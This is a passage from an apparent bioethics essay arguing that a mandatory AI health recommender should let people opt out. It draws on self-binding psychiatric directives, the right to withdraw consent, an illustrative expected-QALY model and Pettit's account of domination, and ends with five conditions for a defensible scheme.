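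Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, argues that Dworkin misunderstands what is wrong with slavery. Sneddon distinguishes "shallow autonomy", which is making particular choices autonomously, from "deep autonomy", which is ruling one's own life. A slave whose master let him make hundreds of small choices would still lack deep autonomy. On this view, even if the scheme's defenders show that healthy people have more options, they still have to explain why someone else should permanently rule an important part of the bookkeeper's life.

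### Ulysses arrangements in psychiatry

The nearest real precedent for people binding their later selves comes from psychiatry. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses arrangement, a person consents in advance to compulsory treatment during a future mental health crisis. The person and a member of the treatment team write and sign the directive together, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*.

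*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about 20 hospital admissions. When he is manic, he lets strangers into his home, and during one episode he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. Doctors usually don't treat him against his will until he is very ill. When he is well, he asks them to step in as soon as an episode begins. He has listed his early signs, such as fast speech, irritability and talking about philosophical questions.

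Under Gergel and Owen's proposal, P would write his directive while well, with a clinician who knew his history. If the signs appeared, staff would offer him the treatment he had approved. If he refused, they would assess whether he could still make the decision, using his own account of how mania affects him. They could treat him by force only if he had lost that ability, and a court or tribunal would oversee the treatment. He could change or cancel the directive as long as he could make the decision.

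P's directive is very different from the AI scheme. It covers one illness, and he has already experienced both that illness and its treatment. It applies only during an episode, and patients with mania often regain the capacity to decide within about a month. P also writes the terms himself. The AI scheme would cover every health decision for life, on terms someone else set, and would bind people who were able to decide.

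Gergel and Owen also reject the comparison between mania and ordinary weakness of will, on which much of the case for the scheme depends. Someone tempted to skip her tablets still has her usual values and can reason with herself, but P can't use his values to hold himself back during a manic episode. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to make treatment decisions. Aching legs don't impair the bookkeeper's capacity in this way.

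Even such narrow arrangements are controversial. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main concern is how to make sure that a person has definitely lost the capacity to decide when doctors step in early. Gergel and Owen criticise a Dutch directive that allowed doctors to detain and treat a woman for six weeks if she showed any two of eight signs. One was unusual spending, and another was inviting people to dinner and buying presents. Without a separate check on her capacity, doctors might have detained her for being generous while she could still make her own decisions.

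Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people have completed one. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes such contracts for these patients, noting that they are usually meant to apply even when the patient will probably be legally competent. If it is doubtful whether doctors may hold a competent woman for six weeks to terms she set herself, a mandatory AI recommender is much harder to justify, because it would bind everyone for life to terms set by someone else.

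### The right to withdraw consent

Medical law and ethics generally let people withdraw their consent. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, gives patients and research participants the right to do so at any time. According to the European Court of Human Rights, 29 states had joined the Convention by September 2021, but Britain is not a member. The Council of Europe's *Informed Consent, Autonomy and Decision-Making*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights, also states this right. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research, requires researchers to tell participants that they can withdraw at any time without reprisal.

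The right to withdraw consent has an exception for emergencies during treatment. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) says a surgeon may have to continue an operation after a patient withdraws consent, if stopping would seriously endanger her health. But this exception applies to a single act that is dangerous to leave half finished. A kidney donor can't get her kidney back, but she can change her mind until the surgeon begins. The bookkeeper makes a new decision each time she takes a tablet, and she can safely stop between tablets.

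States may also restrict the right to protect public health or other people, as when they isolate a patient with a serious infection. The *Explanatory Report* says that protecting the patient's own health is not a general ground for restricting it, with a specific exception for some people with serious mental disorders. The country's economic well-being isn't a ground either. A state that had joined the Convention therefore couldn't justify the AI scheme just by showing that it made people healthier or saved money. If the AI experimented on its users to improve its advice, the scheme might also count as research, and then even public health would not be a ground for stopping people from leaving.

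States could agree on a different convention, so this doesn't settle whether a right to withdraw is worth having. The best reason for having one is that it lets people act on what they learn after they consent.

### What it costs to have no exit

An AI system that works well today may not in ten years. Its developers might release a faulty update, or a new owner might change its aims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system adds 0.10 healthy years (QALYs) to a person's life in each year that it works well. Each year, it has a 3% chance of becoming permanently harmful. Starting that year, it reduces her healthy years by 0.30 annually. After 20 years, how much better or worse off should she expect to be than under ordinary care?

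The chance that the system still works in year *t* is 0.97 to the power *t*. Added up over 20 years, this gives an average of 14.75 good years and 5.25 bad ones. If she can't leave, her expected result is:

14.75 × 0.10 − 5.25 × 0.30 = −0.10 healthy years

She would do slightly better with no AI, even though the system is more likely than not to work well for all 20 years.

Now suppose that she leaves after one bad year and returns to ordinary care. She still gets the benefit of the good years, which is about 1.475 healthy years. There is a 45.6% chance that the system turns harmful at some point in the 20 years, but it then costs her only 0.30. Her expected result is:

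1.475 − 0.456 × 0.30 = +1.34 healthy years

The exit is therefore worth about 1.44 healthy years to her. It also limits her loss in the worst case, where the system turns harmful in the first year. With the exit, she would lose 0.30 healthy years instead of six.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. In the rows about mistakes, 10% of the people in a system that is still working leave at the end of each year and never return.

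| Assumptions | Can't leave | Can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −0.10 | +1.34 |
| 5% chance of turning harmful each year | −1.12 | +1.03 |
| 1% chance of turning harmful each year | +1.21 | +1.75 |
| A harmful system costs only 0.10 a year | +0.95 | +1.43 |
| People take five bad years to leave | −0.10 | +0.84 |
| 10% leave by mistake each year | −0.10 | +0.65 |
| 1% chance of turning harmful, and 10% leave by mistake | +1.21 | +0.79 |
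| Never turns harmful, but 10% leave by mistake | +2.00 | +0.88 |

The last two rows support the case for not letting people leave. If the system is very reliable and people often leave by mistake, they will be healthier on average if nobody can leave. With a 1% chance of failure, this is true once more than about 4% of people leave by mistake each year. Being able to leave also helps less if people are slow to notice that the system is harming them.

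But a government would have to know that the system was this reliable before removing people's way out, and a few years of good results couldn't show that. A system with a 3% annual chance of turning harmful has an 86% chance of working well for its first five years. With a 1% annual chance, the figure is 95%. Five good years are therefore weak evidence of which risk the system carries, although locking people in makes them worse off on average if the risk is 3% and much better off if it is 1%.

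A government could also reduce mistakes while still letting people leave. If people could easily rejoin, someone who left by mistake and returned after a year would lose only 0.10 healthy years. The scheme could ask people why they were leaving and correct any misunderstanding.

A defender might reply that individuals don't need an exit if a regulator can shut the system down. In the original example, a regulator that always did so after one bad year would produce the same average result, +1.34. This reply works well when the system harms everyone at once, but less well when it harms only a few. Suppose the AI adds 0.10 healthy years annually for each of 95 people out of 100 but takes 0.30 from each of the other five. The group gains eight healthy years a year, so a regulator who looked only at the total would keep the system running. If the five could leave, they would avoid the harm and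 the group would gain 9.5.

These figures measure only health. Anyone who also values agency would need a larger health gain before accepting a scheme that people can't opt out of.

### If the system never failed

If the AI never failed, preventing people from opting out would improve average health whenever some would otherwise opt out by mistake. Objections to the scheme would then have to rest on something other than average health.

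#### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Similarly, the bookkeeper might be happy with everything the AI recommends and still be in the power of whoever runs it. They could change its aim from improving her health to cutting their costs, and she could not leave.

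A defender of the mandatory recommender could reply that people can't opt out of the criminal law either. Pettit argues that a law doesn't dominate people if they share equal control over it. A public scheme with published aims, elected ministers and independent courts might meet that standard, but an insurer's scheme would not, so the objection is weaker against a democratic government. Even then, the bookkeeper would have only one vote among millions on whether she must take a tablet that affects nobody else.

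Pettit's theory allows self-binding. In one of his examples, a person gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and says to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, that isn't domination, because the drinker made the rule and can have the key back tomorrow. A health scheme that people had chosen, and could leave after a short notice period, could be defended in the same way.

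#### Changes in what a person values

The bookkeeper might want to live as long as possible at 58 but care more about staying out of hospital at 78. Doctors already recognise that old instructions can go out of date. The Council of Europe says that when a patient can no longer speak for herself, doctors should take account of her earlier wishes but need not always follow them, for example if she expressed them long ago and medicine has since advanced.

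A good AI could keep up with many of these changes. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems supporting a patient over a long period should regularly revise their assumptions about her goals, and that patients should be able to override them. It also warns that advice which was reasonable at first can cause problems if people treat it as a lasting authority.

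If the bookkeeper came to prefer comfort, the AI could recommend more comfortable treatment. But she might also come to want to make her own decisions, which she can't do if she has to follow the AI's recommendations. An AI that took this wish into account might recommend that she leave the scheme. The people running the scheme would then have to either ignore the advice or let her leave.

#### Nobody left to notice a mistake

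Even if the AI never failed, nobody could be confident of that once everyone had to follow it, because there would be little evidence of how patients do on treatments it didn't recommend. Froomkin and colleagues warn of the same problem if doctors always follow an AI.

Mill had a related worry about governments that employ all the ablest people. He thought an official body would sink into routine or rush into half-examined ideas unless equally able people outside it criticised it. A country that closed its other health services would have few doctors left with the independence and experience to criticise the AI, and deskilling would make this worse.

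A defender could reply that a randomly chosen control group in ordinary care would reveal many errors without letting anyone opt out, so this objection is stronger against making everyone follow the AI than against preventing people from opting out. But the comparison would detect only the harms that researchers thought to measure. If many people opted out because a drug made them feel dull, their leaving could alert researchers to a problem missing from the medical records.

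### What would make a mandatory scheme defensible?

None of the arguments for the scheme justifies making it impossible to leave. Weakness of will may justify a delay, and shared benefits may justify a rule that everyone must follow, but neither justifies making people obey one AI for life. A mandatory scheme that people can leave is easier to defend if it meets five conditions.

1. **Compulsion improves health.** It isn't enough to show that people do well when they receive the AI's advice, because they may do well partly by ignoring its mistakes. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatments with help from an AI they were free to overrule. If they had always followed its recommended treatment, only 31.8% of their decisions would have been optimal. They actually did much better than that. That AI's advice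 was often poor, but the same problem could arise with a better one. Researchers should therefore compare people who must follow the AI with people who receive the same advice and may refuse it.

2. **The scheme covers few decisions.** It should be limited to cases where other people's health is at stake, or where nearly everyone would want the same thing and following the advice is only a minor burden. That would rule out the pianist's cancer treatment and the bookkeeper's statin.

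3. **People can really leave.** They should be able to do so without giving a reason, after a short notice period at most, and without losing their health cover. The country would also have to keep enough doctors who can work without the AI. People who leave should be able to come back.

4. **Someone independent checks the results.** That body should have its own experts and a comparison group, look for harm to small groups as well as the average, and have the power to suspend the scheme.

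5. **The scheme expires.** It should end after a few years unless parliament renews it on the basis of new evidence.

A scheme for antibiotics could meet these conditions. Pharmacies would supply antibiotics to a patient only if the AI agreed that she needed them. A patient who didn't want the AI to decide could have a doctor apply the same medical rules instead. The country would still benefit from using fewer antibiotics, because that benefit depends on everyone following the rules, whether the AI or a doctor applies them.

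If the AI recommends a statin to the bookkeeper, a health service could at most require her to hear the recommendation and confirm that she understands what she is refusing. Also enrolling her in a programme that sent her the tablets would be little different from a default if she could leave the same day.
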